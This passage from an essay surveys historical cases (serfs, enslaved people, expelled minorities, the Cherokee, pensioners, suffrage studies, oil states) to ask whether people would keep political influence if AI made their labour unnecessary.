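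Estonian serfs had almost nowhere to go. German-speaking nobles and townspeople made up only 3 to 4 percent of the population, but they controlled access to the towns. Manor lords also ran the local courts and returned one another's runaways. After serfdom was abolished between 1816 and 1819, peasants gained the right to move, and those who left went to manors that demanded about 2.3 fewer days of labour per *haken*. But the landowners kept the land and could demand labour as rent until the middle of the century.

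### Enslaved workers

Nearly four million people were enslaved in the United States in 1860. Their labour was very useful to their enslavers, and the cotton they grew made up more than half of the country's exports. Domar thought the South fitted his theory almost too neatly, because it had empty, fertile land and a crop that sold well.

He also explained that when people are bought and sold, their owner gets the whole gain from any rise in the value of their work. The price of an enslaved person is roughly the value today of everything that person will produce beyond the cost of upkeep. If that surplus is $100 a year for 20 years and the interest rate is 6 percent, the price is about $1,150. If a new machine or a higher cotton price raises the surplus to $200 a year, the price of the enslaved person doubles. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that such a market makes enslaved people worse off, because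 it moves them to the most productive employers, who use the most force.

In their model, force always harms the worker more than it benefits the employer. But this did not end slavery, because the workers who were harmed had no say. Domar similarly argued that even if free workers produce more and the country would benefit from emancipation, an owner compares the extra output with the extra wages he would have to pay.

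Owners at least had a financial reason to keep such expensive workers alive. This is the kind of minimum protection Duvenaud trusts, but slavery in the Caribbean suggests it depends on the cost of a replacement. Ships landed about two million Africans in the British Caribbean, yet fewer than 700,000 enslaved people lived there when Parliament abolished slavery in the 1830s. About 400,000 Africans arrived in what became the United States, and their numbers grew tenfold. Tropical disease and exhausting work growing sugar account for much of the difference. But until Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, a Caribbean planter could also work people to death and buy others.

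Enslaved people gained their freedom when they or their allies had other kinds of power. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, they defeated Napoleon's army and founded Haiti in 1804. In the British colonies, Parliament abolished slavery after a long public campaign and several revolts, and the government compensated the owners. In the United States, slavery ended only through a civil war, in which about 180,000 Black soldiers fought for the Union.

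### Wealthy minorities without protection

The Jews of medieval England depended almost entirely on the king. He protected them because he could tax them more or less at will, and much of what he took came from their loans to Christians. They needed his permission to sell property or negotiate debts, according to The National Archives' *Jews in England 1290*. By the 1260s, representatives of knights who had fallen into debt were calling for limits on Jewish lending. In 1275 Edward I banned Jews from lending money for a living and told them to become merchants, labourers or farmers. *England's Jewish Solution*, a review of the historian Robin Mundill's book in Reviews in History, reports his finding that they were becoming merchants.

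This did not save them. Edward had run up large debts in his wars and needed Parliament's consent for a new tax. The University of Oxford's *Why were the Jews expelled from England in 1290?* explains that Parliament granted the tax in return for an order expelling the Jews. The tax raised about £116,000. Decades of special taxes had left the Jews too poor to offer Edward nearly as much, and he could now borrow from Italian bankers instead.

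Some 2,000 to 3,000 people had to leave. They could take their movable goods, and the king allowed some of them to sell their houses. But records of the houses that fell to the Crown suggest that a considerable number failed to sell, according to The Manchester Historian's *The Edict of Expulsion*. Edward also took over the debts that Christians owed the Jews. Many went to France, whose king seized the property of its Jews and expelled them in 1306. England did not let Jews settle openly again until the 1650s.

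Persecutions during the Black Death offer a larger test of whether economic usefulness protected Jews. Jedwab and colleagues report that at least 363 European cities had Jewish communities just before the plague, and that their neighbours killed or expelled about half of these communities during it. Many Christians blamed Jews for the disease. Yet among 124 cities with good records, those where the plague killed more people were less likely to attack their Jews, probably because they had lost so many merchants, doctors and lenders that they needed Jews to do this work. This protection was about 50 percent stronger where Jews lent money, but it disappeared where other lenders were available nearby.

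Usefulness therefore protected some people who had few rights and no army, but only while nobody else could do the same work. The protection also depended on what their neighbours believed, and was weaker near places where Christians had earlier accused Jews of murdering children and in cities that the plague reached around Christmas or Easter. Violence was less severe under the Holy Roman Emperor or a powerful prince than in free cities and lands under a bishop, perhaps because a secure ruler had more to lose if a community he could tax was destroyed.

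On 4 August 1972 Uganda's military ruler, Idi Amin, announced the expulsion of the country's Asians, which took about three months. Their families had mostly come from India under British rule. They numbered an estimated 60,000 to 80,000, less than 1 percent of the population, but they dominated trade. Most Africans had little share in this prosperity and lived apart from the Asians, which made the Asians an easy scapegoat. By a common estimate they paid about 90 percent of the country's taxes, but this did not protect them. According to Van Hear (2012), in *Four decades after the expulsion of Ugandan Asians*, Amin used the expulsion to distract people from Uganda's troubles and made them worse.

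Citizenship also gave Uganda's Asians little protection. The National Archives' *Ugandan Asians* recounts Amin's argument that he could expel even those who had become Ugandan citizens, because all Asians had once been British subjects. He later withdrew the order against citizens, but officials tore up the papers of people who came to prove their citizenship, according to the scholar Mahmood Mamdani, who was himself expelled and is quoted in Daily Monitor's *Asian dilemma too white for Uganda too black for Britain*.

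Wikipedia's *Expulsion of Asians from Uganda* reports that 5,655 firms, ranches, farms and estates were confiscated, along with homes and cars. People leaving for Britain could take £55 in cash. Uganda's Expropriated Properties Act (1982) provided for the return of property to its former owners, ten years after the expulsion and three years after Tanzanian troops overthrew Amin. Progress was slow at first, and the committee handling the returns issued titles to only 12 former owners in its first six weeks, according to Hansard (1984), the record of the British Parliament. Some families eventually recovered a great deal, but about fifty families had owned most of the large properties, and most of the expelled Asians had been shopkeepers, teachers and civil servants with little to reclaim.

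About 28,000 of them went to Britain, where many former business owners took factory jobs. In *The Long-Term Outcomes of Refugees*, Anders, Burgess and Portes (2018) used the 2011 census to see how East African Asians had fared, including those from Kenya, Tanzania and Malawi. Among those aged about 41 to 56, most of whom had arrived as children, 16.5 percent were in the highest class of occupations, compared with about 12.3 percent of other people their age, and about 35 percent had degrees, compared with 30 percent. The older group, who had arrived as young adults, did about as well as other people their age.

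The census has no information on income and left out people who had died or moved away, but the figures clearly show that most of these families did not remain poor. Amin could seize their shops but not their education, and another country let them in and needed workers. Their skills seem to have lasted longer than their money, as in the rich English families that Clark and Cummins studied.

### A people whose land others wanted

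In the eighteenth century British traders bought deerskins from Cherokee hunters in the mountains of the American Southeast, and Britain and France both wanted the Cherokee as allies. By the 1820s the deerskin trade had collapsed and the United States had no serious rival in the region. White settlers had little use for the Cherokee but wanted their land for cotton and, after prospectors found gold there in the late 1820s, for mining.

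The Cherokee had more formal power and organisation than most peoples in their position. They had treaties with the United States, a written constitution and a newspaper in their own language. Some were wealthy planters who owned enslaved people. When Georgia claimed authority over their territory, they challenged the claim in court. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that the state's laws had no force there. Georgia ignored the ruling and gave away Cherokee land by lottery, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to stop it.

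In 1835 a small group of Cherokee without authority from their government signed a treaty that exchanged the nation's eastern land for $5 million and territory in the West. The principal chief, John Ross, sent Congress a protest with more than 15,000 names. The Senate approved the treaty anyway, with just enough votes for the required two-thirds majority. In 1838 about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen began rounding up those who had stayed. Roughly 16,000 Cherokee were removed to what is now Oklahoma, and the usual estimate is that about 4,000 died in the camps and on the journey. That estimate comes from a missionary doctor who travelled with them, and later estimates differ widely.

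During the same years, planters paid hundreds of dollars for each enslaved worker they brought to Georgia and Alabama to grow cotton. Neither the enslaved workers nor the Cherokee had votes or enough armed force to resist. Planters brought in enslaved workers because they needed their labour, while the government forced the Cherokee off land that settlers wanted. Elsewhere in the Americas, Spanish colonists wanted Indigenous people's labour as well as their land, so they often kept them in place and forced them to farm and mine.

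The Cherokee case partly supports Duvenaud's worry about a family's acre of land, because legal title did not protect land that a stronger party wanted. But the settlers were millions of voters who wanted farms. Whether demand for people's land would be as urgent in a machine economy depends on how scarce land and energy become and on who decides how to use them.

### Pensioners

Retired people are the closest existing parallel to the woman whose government halved her payment. Most of them do no paid work and depend on money that the state could legally reduce. Yet in most rich democracies they live reasonably well. Around 2020, about 14 percent of people over 65 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, lived on less than half of the median income, compared with 11 percent of the whole population. In France and Denmark, fewer than 5 percent of older people were poor by this measure.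 Public pensions cost OECD countries nearly 8 percent of GDP on average, and Italy spent about 16 percent.

Votes are part of the explanation. In the 2020 American presidential election, 76 percent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 percent of those aged 18 to 24. The official American poverty rate, which uses a fixed standard of living, fell from 35 percent in 1959 to about 10 percent in 2023 among people aged 65 and over. Among children, who also produce little but cannot vote, it fell only from 27 to 15 percent. This comparison doesn't prove that votes made the difference, because children share the incomes of young parents, and voters may think that old people have earned their pensions.

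President Franklin Roosevelt counted on that belief. He insisted that American workers pay into Social Security, the public pension system, so that they would feel entitled to their pensions and no later politician could take them away. But the contributions give workers much less protection in law. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, had paid them for 19 years when the government deported him in 1956 because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. It also stopped his pension. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that his contributions gave him no property right to it. Congress could cut every pension in the same way, but most pensioners, unlike Nestor, can vote against politicians who try.

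Votes are not enough to protect a group's income either. Older South Koreans vote at high rates, but about 40 percent of them are poor by the OECD measure. The national pension started only in 1988, so many of them paid in for just a few years or not at all. Families traditionally supported their older members, but this support has declined faster than pensions have grown. Greek pensioners did have established rights, but governments cut their pensions about a dozen times after 2010 because the country's foreign lenders demanded savings.

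Younger people also have their own reasons to protect pensions. A cut today threatens the pensions they expect to receive, and many would have to support their parents if the state did not. Because governments need younger people's work and taxes, pensioners benefit from their children's economic influence as well as from their own votes. A basic income in an automated country might have even more voters behind it than pensions do. But if a few people owned the machines that funded it, the owners would not expect to need it themselves, and the voters' children would have no work to withhold.

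### Which combinations protected people

| Group | What helped them | What they lacked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| English peasants after the Black Death | Scarce labour and other places to work | Votes, arms to match the king's | Serfdom almost gone by 1500 |
| Estonian serfs | Scarce labour | Other places to work, fair courts, arms | More forced labour after each plague |
| Enslaved people in the American South | Highly valuable labour | Legal rights, freedom to leave, arms | Bondage until the Civil War |
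| Jews in England | Money, and usefulness to the king for a time | Secure rights, arms, a permanent ally | Expulsion and loss of property |
| Ugandan Asians | Money and skills, and in many cases British passports | Arms, political influence, rights that officials respected | Expulsion and loss of property, but recovery abroad |
| Cherokee | Land, treaties and a court ruling | Labour that settlers needed, arms to match the army's | Removal and many deaths |
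| Pensioners in rich democracies | Votes, past contributions and working relatives | Present production | Mostly secure, with exceptions |

The serfs and enslaved workers show that being useful does not guarantee good treatment, but usefulness did help other groups. It helped English peasants a great deal because they could take their labour elsewhere. It also helped some Jewish communities that could not easily leave, because the cities around them could not replace their work.

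These cases are much weaker evidence of which combinations are sufficient. Historians remember the expulsion of a rich minority better than the centuries in which one lived undisturbed. The Parsis in India and the Chinese merchants of Thailand kept much of their wealth for generations without an armed force of their own, though the Thai government at times discriminated against the Chinese. To learn how often wealth alone protects people, a researcher would need a list of all such minorities, including those that rulers left alone. The study of 124 cities during the Black Death comes closest, but it covers only one minority in one crisis.

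The groups also differed in religion, race and the type of government they lived under, any of which could explain part of what happened to them. Pensioners are the only group in the table that had secure votes, and they live in much richer and more law-abiding countries than the other groups did. Those conditions may protect them as much as their votes do.

The groups that escaped or recovered most fully did so partly because someone else wanted their labour. English peasants could work for another lord or move to a town, and Ugandan Asians could find work in Britain. AI could remove this option for everyone at once, because employers in other towns and countries would have the same machines.

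## What gaining and losing the vote did to people's lives

Pensioners in rich democracies have reliable courts and working relatives as well as votes, so their case can't show how much the votes contribute. Comparing countries doesn't settle the matter either, because growing richer may bring a country both elections and clinics. Fujiwara (2015) notes in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* that some researchers find that democracies spend more on their people, while others find that democracies and dictatorships adopt much the same policies.

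A natural experiment can separate the vote from these other advantages. Suppose two neighbouring states each spend $10 per person on health. One gives poor people the vote, and five years later it spends $16 while its neighbour spends $12. The neighbour's extra $2 shows what would probably have happened anyway, which leaves $4 as the effect of the vote:

*(16 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 4*

This is right only if the two states would otherwise have changed in the same way. Politicians who give poor people the vote may already care about them and plan to spend more on them. The best cases are therefore those where something unrelated to people's welfare decided who could vote and when.

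### Votes and children's health

American women gained the vote at different times, because many states granted it years before the Nineteenth Amendment extended it nationwide in 1920. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2008) used these differences in timing to estimate how women's votes affected child deaths. Child deaths fell by 8 to 15 percent after women gained the vote, or about 20,000 a year nationwide. State health spending rose by 36 percent within a year and by 81 percent within five, according to Fujiwara's summary of the results.

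Much of the money went to campaigns that sent health workers door to door to teach hygiene. Scientists had recently learned how bacteria spread disease, but many families did not yet know how to protect their children. Deaths fell only from infections that better hygiene can prevent. If rising incomes had explained the decline, we would expect deaths from other causes to have fallen too.

The main weakness is that most of the early states chose to give women the vote, so a strong reform movement could have won both women's suffrage and more money for public health. The sudden rise in spending makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

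Brazil provides a cleaner test because officials there extended the vote in practice without meaning to. In the 1990s almost a quarter of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note, yet voters had to write a candidate's name or five-digit number on a paper ballot. In 1998, voters in the state of São Paulo chose among 1,265 candidates for the state legislature. Across the country, about a quarter of the votes for state legislators were blank or invalid. The election authority then introduced a machine with a telephone-style keypad that displayed the candidate's photograph and warned voters who typed a wrong number. The authority mainly wanted to count votes faster. Invalid votes also fell, which the machine's head designer called a surprise.

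In 1998 there were too few voting machines for every municipality, so only those with more than 40,500 registered voters received them. Fujiwara compared municipalities just above and just below this cutoff, which were similar in income, schooling and turnout. The machines raised the share of valid votes by about 12 percentage points. The increase was larger where more people were illiterate, and the additional votes seem to have gone disproportionately to left-wing parties.

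To find out whether these votes changed policy, he compared Brazil's 27 states. A state where 80 percent of voters lived in the larger municipalities moved most of its voters to machines in 1998 and the rest in 2002. A state where only 20 percent did moved most of them in 2002. Health spending grew faster in states like the first after 1998 and in states like the second after 2002, as we would expect if the machines mattered.

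Over eight years, a complete switch to voting machines raised the share of state budgets spent on health by 3.4 percentage points, or about a third. Poorer Brazilians rely on public health care, while many richer ones pay for private care. Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the share with at least seven prenatal check-ups rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of underweight births fell by half a percentage point from an average of 7.7 percent. More educated mothers saw no such change.

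The study covers only 27 states, so the estimate for check-ups is imprecise and could be due to chance. The evidence on health spending is much stronger. Total state spending did not clearly rise, so the extra money for health came from other parts of the budget, mostly a category called administration and planning. Fujiwara could not tell whether the states had cut waste or useful programmes.

### Losing the vote in the American South

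After the Civil War, Black men in the South voted in large numbers under the protection of federal troops. In 1868 they held 74 of the 128 seats in South Carolina's legislature. *Was Freedom Road a Dead End* (2025) finds that Black Southerners made greater economic and social progress in places with federal troops or offices of the Freedmen's Bureau, the agency that helped former slaves. This was probably because Black political power led to higher property taxes, which paid for schools. The gains lasted into the early twentieth century but were smaller in cotton plantation areas. The army and the Bureau chose where to station their people, so these places may have differed in other ways.

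Federal troops left the South in the 1870s, and white Democrats regained control through violence and fraud. Black men still voted in many places until southern states introduced poll taxes and literacy tests, mostly after 1890. A poll tax was at most $2, but sharecroppers had little cash, and they often had to pay six to nine months before the election. Some states also demanded the tax for every earlier year of residence.

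In *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, Naidu (2012) compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders between 1870 and 1920. These counties had similar soil, crops and racial attitudes, but their states restricted voting at different times. Each new poll tax or literacy test reduced turnout by 8 to 22 percent, depending on the type of election. The number of teachers per Black child fell by 10 to 23 percent, while the number per white child did not change. The Black population fell by about 4 percent as families left, and the value of farmland rose by about 3.5 percent, probably in part because landowners paid less tax.

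Naidu estimates that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15 percent of their yearly income, while landowners gained 12 percent. The estimate of the workers' loss depends on an economic model that uses the number of people who moved away to calculate how much worse life had become.

States also passed segregation laws in these years, so losing the vote may not explain all of the harm. The border counties lie in only 12 states. When Naidu used all southern counties instead, the effects on turnout and schools remained, but those on land values and migration were no longer clear. The political scientist V. O. Key believed that the voting laws merely confirmed an exclusion that had already happened. The historian J. Morgan Kousser argued that they were essential to it, as *A Poll Tax by Any Other Name* recounts. Naidu's results support Kousser. Presidential turnout fell by about 25 percent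 right after the laws passed, and it had not been falling beforehand relative to the county across the border.

Black families who could no longer vote still had some influence, because landowners needed their labour. In 1910 North Carolina's school superintendent warned that taking away their "meager educational opportunities" would drive the best of them out of the state and leave employers short of workers. The economist Robert Margo found that families did move in search of better schools, and that this led local governments to provide some schooling even where Black parents had no vote. *The Political Economy of Segregated Schools* (Margo 1990) also describes how spending on Black pupils fell relative to spending on white pupils and later recovered. Much of the recovery came before most Black Southerners could vote again, but their schools remained far worse than white schools.

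### Regaining it in 1965

In the 1960s, seven of the eleven southern states still had literacy tests, which white registrars used to reject Black applicants whatever their education. At a 1958 hearing in Alabama, six of the people who complained that registrars had turned them away had doctorates. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished these tests and allowed the president to send federal officials to register voters. Average Black registration in the seven states rose from 34 percent in 1964 to about 57 percent within three years of the Act.

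In *Valuing the Vote* (2012), Cascio and Washington studied how southern states then distributed money to local governments, most of it for schools. Counties with larger Black populations gained more than other counties in the same state, and this difference was larger in the seven states than in the four that had no literacy tests to abolish. For every 10 percentage points of Black population, a county in the seven states received an additional 5 percent per person over about fifteen years. The average county there gained 12.4 percent. A later version of the study puts the gain at 16.4 percent over twenty years, according to Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015).

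Black Southerners still held few state offices, so white politicians must have made most of these decisions. In 1963 Alabama's governor, George Wallace, promised segregation forever. By 1971 he was saying that Alabama belonged to Black and white people alike, and he later courted Black voters. Whatever he privately believed, their votes gave him a reason to offer them something.

The seven states were poorer and had larger Black populations than the other four, so the two groups might have changed differently even without the Act. Cascio and Washington adjusted for poverty, civil rights activism and school desegregation and still found the effect. But the effect appears only when they give populous counties more weight than small ones. They defend this choice because they want to know what happened to the average person, not the average county.

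### Whose opinions policy follows

These studies suggest that politicians respond when a group gains or loses the vote. Yet people who have had the vote for decades may still have little say over particular policies. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a change in federal policy, and checked whether the government made each change within four years.

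"Testing Theories of American Politics" compared how the views of middle-income people, the views of people richer than 90 percent of the population, and the positions of powerful interest groups affected whether proposed US policies were adopted. With the other two held constant, support among middle-income people made almost no difference. About 30 percent of proposals were adopted whether few or many of these people wanted them. But proposals were adopted 18 percent of the time when one in five affluent people favoured them, and 45 percent of the time when four in five did.

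Ordinary people still often got what they wanted, because affluent people usually wanted it too, which Gilens and Page call "democracy by coincidence". In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien argue that disagreements between the rich and the middle class are too rare and too evenly settled to show that the rich rule. The two groups agreed more than 90 percent of the time, and the rich won only slightly more often when they disagreed, according to Washington Monthly's *To Influence Policy You Have to Be More Than Rich* (2016). Gilens objects that counting majorities this way treats a bare majority like an overwhelming one, even though proposals need broad support to overcome Washington's strong bias towards the status quo.

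The political scientist Peter Enns has a different criticism. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns shows that even where the two groups differ, policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed the middle class and ignored the affluent. In a newer article, which the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed with him in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), he argues that Gilens's earlier work went wrong by leaving out policies on which rich and poor agreed. An example adapted from a comment on Gelman's post shows how this can mislead. Suppose politicians give rich and poor equal weight:

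| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A researcher who looked only at B and C would see support among the poor rise from 30 to 70 percent while the chance of success stayed the same. The poor would seem to have no influence, although they had half the influence. But the rich would seem powerless too, so this mistake alone can't explain why Gilens found influence only for the rich. Gilens and Page also kept all their policies and considered both groups at once, which avoids the mistake. Enns says other common methods can mislead just as badly. He also finds that proposals are more likely to become law when affluent people favour them more than others do, though he doubts that politicians are responding to that difference.

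Gelman accepts that poorer voters have some influence but still thinks the rich have much more. The surveys provide little information about the very rich, since the affluent group represents households with incomes of about $146,000 a year. They also don't measure influence over which policies get proposed. A politician who fears older voters will rarely propose abolishing pensions, so the surveys can't show how well those votes protect pensions. The very rich may also keep ideas they dislike from reaching a vote.

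Rich and middle-income people could also agree less often if AI did most of the work. Both groups now gain from good roads and a growing economy. Suppose a government always sides with the rich. If the rich agree with most people on 90 of 100 proposals, most people still get their way on those 90. If the owners of the machines and people living on state payments agreed on only 40, that number would fall to 40 without any change to the constitution. Votes that now seem to matter little could then be the only thing stopping the owners from deciding the other 60.

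### Votes without useful work

The people in the four suffrage studies also had other kinds of influence. Black Southerners worked, paid taxes, served in the army and could boycott shops. Brazil's poorer voters could strike. Gaining or losing the vote did not change this. A Brazilian farm worker had the same job whether he voted on paper or by machine. The studies therefore show that a vote can help people who are already useful to others, but not how much it would help people nobody needed.

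One can write the effect of a vote as

*a + c·L*

where *L* is 1 if others need the voters' work, taxes and military service, and 0 if they do not. The number *a* is what the vote achieves by itself, and *c* is what it achieves only because the voters are also useful. The studies measure *a + c*. If a vote brings a poor district an extra $10 per child for schools, *a* might be 9 and *c* might be 1, in which case full automation would cost the district only a dollar. If the numbers were the other way round, it would lose almost everything.

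Voters without paid work provide some evidence about *a*. Fewer than a quarter of American women had paid jobs in 1920, yet politicians increased health spending when women gained the vote. However, households depended on women's unpaid work, and the children whose lives the extra spending saved were future workers and soldiers. Pensioners are a better example, though they too benefit from their children's usefulness.

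Unemployed people in Britain had a harder time. Until 1918, people who accepted poor relief lost the right to vote. After Parliament ended this rule, they could help elect the local boards that decided how much relief to pay. Some boards in areas of mass unemployment, such as West Ham in London, were comparatively generous and ran up large debts. In 1926 Parliament allowed the health minister, Neville Chamberlain, to replace such boards with his own appointees. He did so in West Ham and two other districts, and the appointees cut relief. The unemployed had enough votes to win locally but not nationally. In a fully automated country, people without work would be a majority everywhere, so working taxpayers could not outvote them.

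People who depend on someone else for their income may also be unable to vote freely. Naidu cites a study of Chile, where landowners controlled the votes of tenant workers until the country introduced an effective secret ballot. Land prices then fell most in areas with many such workers, because buying an estate no longer gave the owner control of their votes. A government that paid everyone's income could put similar pressure on voters if AI systems could work out how each person had voted.

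Even if people had no useful work, they could vote on who instructs the AI systems that run the ministries. Politicians who wanted to win would have a reason to court people they disliked, as Wallace did. Elections also show people how many others want a change, which is hard to discover under a dictatorship. But all of this works only if the losing side hands over control and the new government's orders take effect.

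In the past, gaining and losing the vote both depended on human officials. Some officials would refuse to help a president who ignored an election result, and an AI system might not refuse. But human officials also broke the law to keep people from voting, as Alabama's registrars did when they rejected applicants with doctorates. An AI registrar that applied the rules fairly would have registered those applicants, but one ordered to reject Black applicants would have turned them all away, including the few whom a human registrar might have let through.

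Black men had a constitutional right to vote from 1870, but for about fifty years after the southern states restricted voting, fewer than one in ten Black Southerners could register. Most regained effective power only when the federal government enforced their right. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the mechanism the federal government had used to stop states from introducing new discriminatory voting rules. Raze, in a University of Oregon dissertation, found no sign that the gap between Black and white turnout widened in the affected states afterwards. By then Black Southerners had their own elected officials, experienced civil rights lawyers and a major party that could not win in the South without them.

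## How rulers treat people whose taxes and soldiers they do not need

Black Southerners had a constitutional right to vote for decades before the federal government made states respect it. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect governments to lose interest in most people's welfare, and so in their rights, once they get their income from AI.

Kulveit and colleagues think governments look after people partly because people are useful to them. Suppose schooling a child costs a government $100,000 and raises her lifetime earnings by $400,000. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets back $120,000, so even a selfish ruler would pay for her schooling. If AI does most of the work and schooling raises her earnings by only $50,000, the government gets back $15,000. A ruler would then pay for her schooling only out of kindness or fear.

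Some governments, called rentier states, already live mainly on sales of oil or minerals and need little tax from their people. The term "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than others. *The Intelligence Curse* cites the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals. In 2024, almost three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day.

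Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs some people to run its wells, offices and army, and its ruler has a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. Neither would be true of a fully automated state. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies provided a share of revenue similar to oil's in those two countries, governments would have much less reason to care whether people could earn a living.

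This claim is easier to test than the broader argument that useful work protects every other kind of influence, because dozens of governments have relied on oil revenue for decades.

### Does oil keep dictators in power?

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He rated each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and allowed for other influences, including income, religion and the country's rating five years earlier. Countries whose economies relied more on oil exports were less democratic five years later. A country that relied on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would lose 1.5 points. The effect was largest in poor countries. He estimated that a new field exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lower the rating of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income was $800 a year, but by only 0.16 points if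 it was $8,000.

Ross gave three possible explanations, which could all be true. Rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people demand less of them. They can pay for a stronger army and police. Oil can also make a country rich without the education and skilled jobs that help people elsewhere to organise. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ more people and are a less easy source of money for the state, did not make countries less democratic.

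But Saudi Arabia differs from Portugal in much more than oil. One remedy is to compare each country with itself over time, which cancels out its religion, geography and early history. Ross mentioned in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he did this. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo then made the same comparison with data going back to 1800. In 2011 they reported no sign that countries became less democratic as their income from resources grew. They also examined 53 countries that relied on resources, and found that democracy and resource income rose and fell together in 19 of them and moved in opposite directions in only 8.

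Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil began to matter only around 1980. Before 1918 no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person a year, and in 1949 only four did. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Before these changes, dictators did not have large oil revenues with which to buy support.

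The table shows the yearly chance of a change from dictatorship to democracy.

| Period | Less than $100 of oil per person | More than $100 of oil per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the later rates, about 53 percent of dictatorships without much oil would become democracies within twenty years, compared with 27 percent of those with oil. Countries that produced more than $500 of oil per person had a 0.74 percent chance of becoming democracies each year, or about 14 percent over twenty years.

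Andersen and Ross also explain that looking only at the 53 resource countries was misleading, because many of them became more democratic after the mid-1970s but countries without oil changed much more.

Their result survives when they compare each country with itself, but the average effect is modest. An extra $2,618 of oil per person lowers a country's democracy score by between 1 and 4.7 points out of 100 over five years, depending on whether the change in oil's effect is dated to 1980 or 1984. They admit that they can't prove that the seizure of oil profits caused this change. Oil also does not have the same effect everywhere. The political scientist Thad Dunning found that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, according to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*

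*The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), a later review of the research, concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. There is much less evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. If AI income works like oil income, this is good news for rich democracies that may soon earn a large income from AI.

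### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years when drillers found a large oil field off its coast in 1969. It already had an honest civil service, reliable courts and a critical press. The government puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad, and since 2017 it has aimed to spend no more than about 3 percent of the fund each year. Drago and Laine put the fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian, so 3 percent is about $9,000 per person a year.

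Norway shows that a democracy can share a large unearned income, in this case from oil and gas, with its people. But the Norwegian state has never stopped needing them. It gets most of its revenue from other sources, mainly taxes on people's work, spending and businesses, and it conscripts women as well as men. Its history therefore can't show how a democracy would treat citizens whose taxes and military service it did not need.

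A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to prove that good institutions explain their different outcomes. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are easier to compare. Both were desperately poor in the early 1970s, and one autocrat then ruled each for decades. From 1995 to 2014, both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) reports that child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the oil money.

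Eibl and Hertog think oil-rich rulers provide good public services when an organised mass movement threatens to overthrow them. Oman's sultan faced such a movement in the southern region of Dhofar, where a rebellion began in 1965 and Marxists soon took over its leadership. He had built almost no schools or hospitals. In 1970 his son Qaboos overthrew him with British help and began to build them across the country. Qaboos also defeated the rebels by the mid-1970s, with help from British officers and Iranian troops.

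To see whether this happened elsewhere, Eibl and Hertog compared each threatened country with a weighted mix of other countries that had developed similarly before the threat. Over the fifteen years after a threat appeared, secondary school enrolment in oil-rich countries was about 15 percentage points higher than the comparison predicted. Countries without much oil showed no such gain, probably because their rulers could not afford both soldiers and schools. Separatist rebellions led to no such gains either, since people who want their own state are hard to win over with public services. The result for schools rests on only nine countries, and rulers also used more violence against their opponents during the same period.

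Drago and Laine doubt that this kind of pressure would work against a ruler with advanced AI. A ruler who gave way could return to repression later. AI surveillance could find opponents before they organised, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. Eibl and Hertog expect generous services to last once people have them, because cutting them gives opponents a cause to rally around. But a ruler confident of suppressing any protest would have little reason to fear this.

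Kuwait shows that a comfortable life can be insecure when people have little say in government. Kuwaitis pay no income tax, and most of those who work have government jobs. They had the most powerful elected parliament in the Gulf until the emir suspended it in May 2024 for up to four years. Since then the government has taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it by marrying Kuwaitis. Citizenship entitles people to state jobs, housing aid and pensions, so those who lost it now depend on whatever exceptions the government chooses to make.

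### Did mass armies win people the vote?

Rulers have also needed people as soldiers. Duvenaud argues that countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built better armies and so outcompeted others. If this is why ordinary people gained influence, they could lose it once machines do the fighting.

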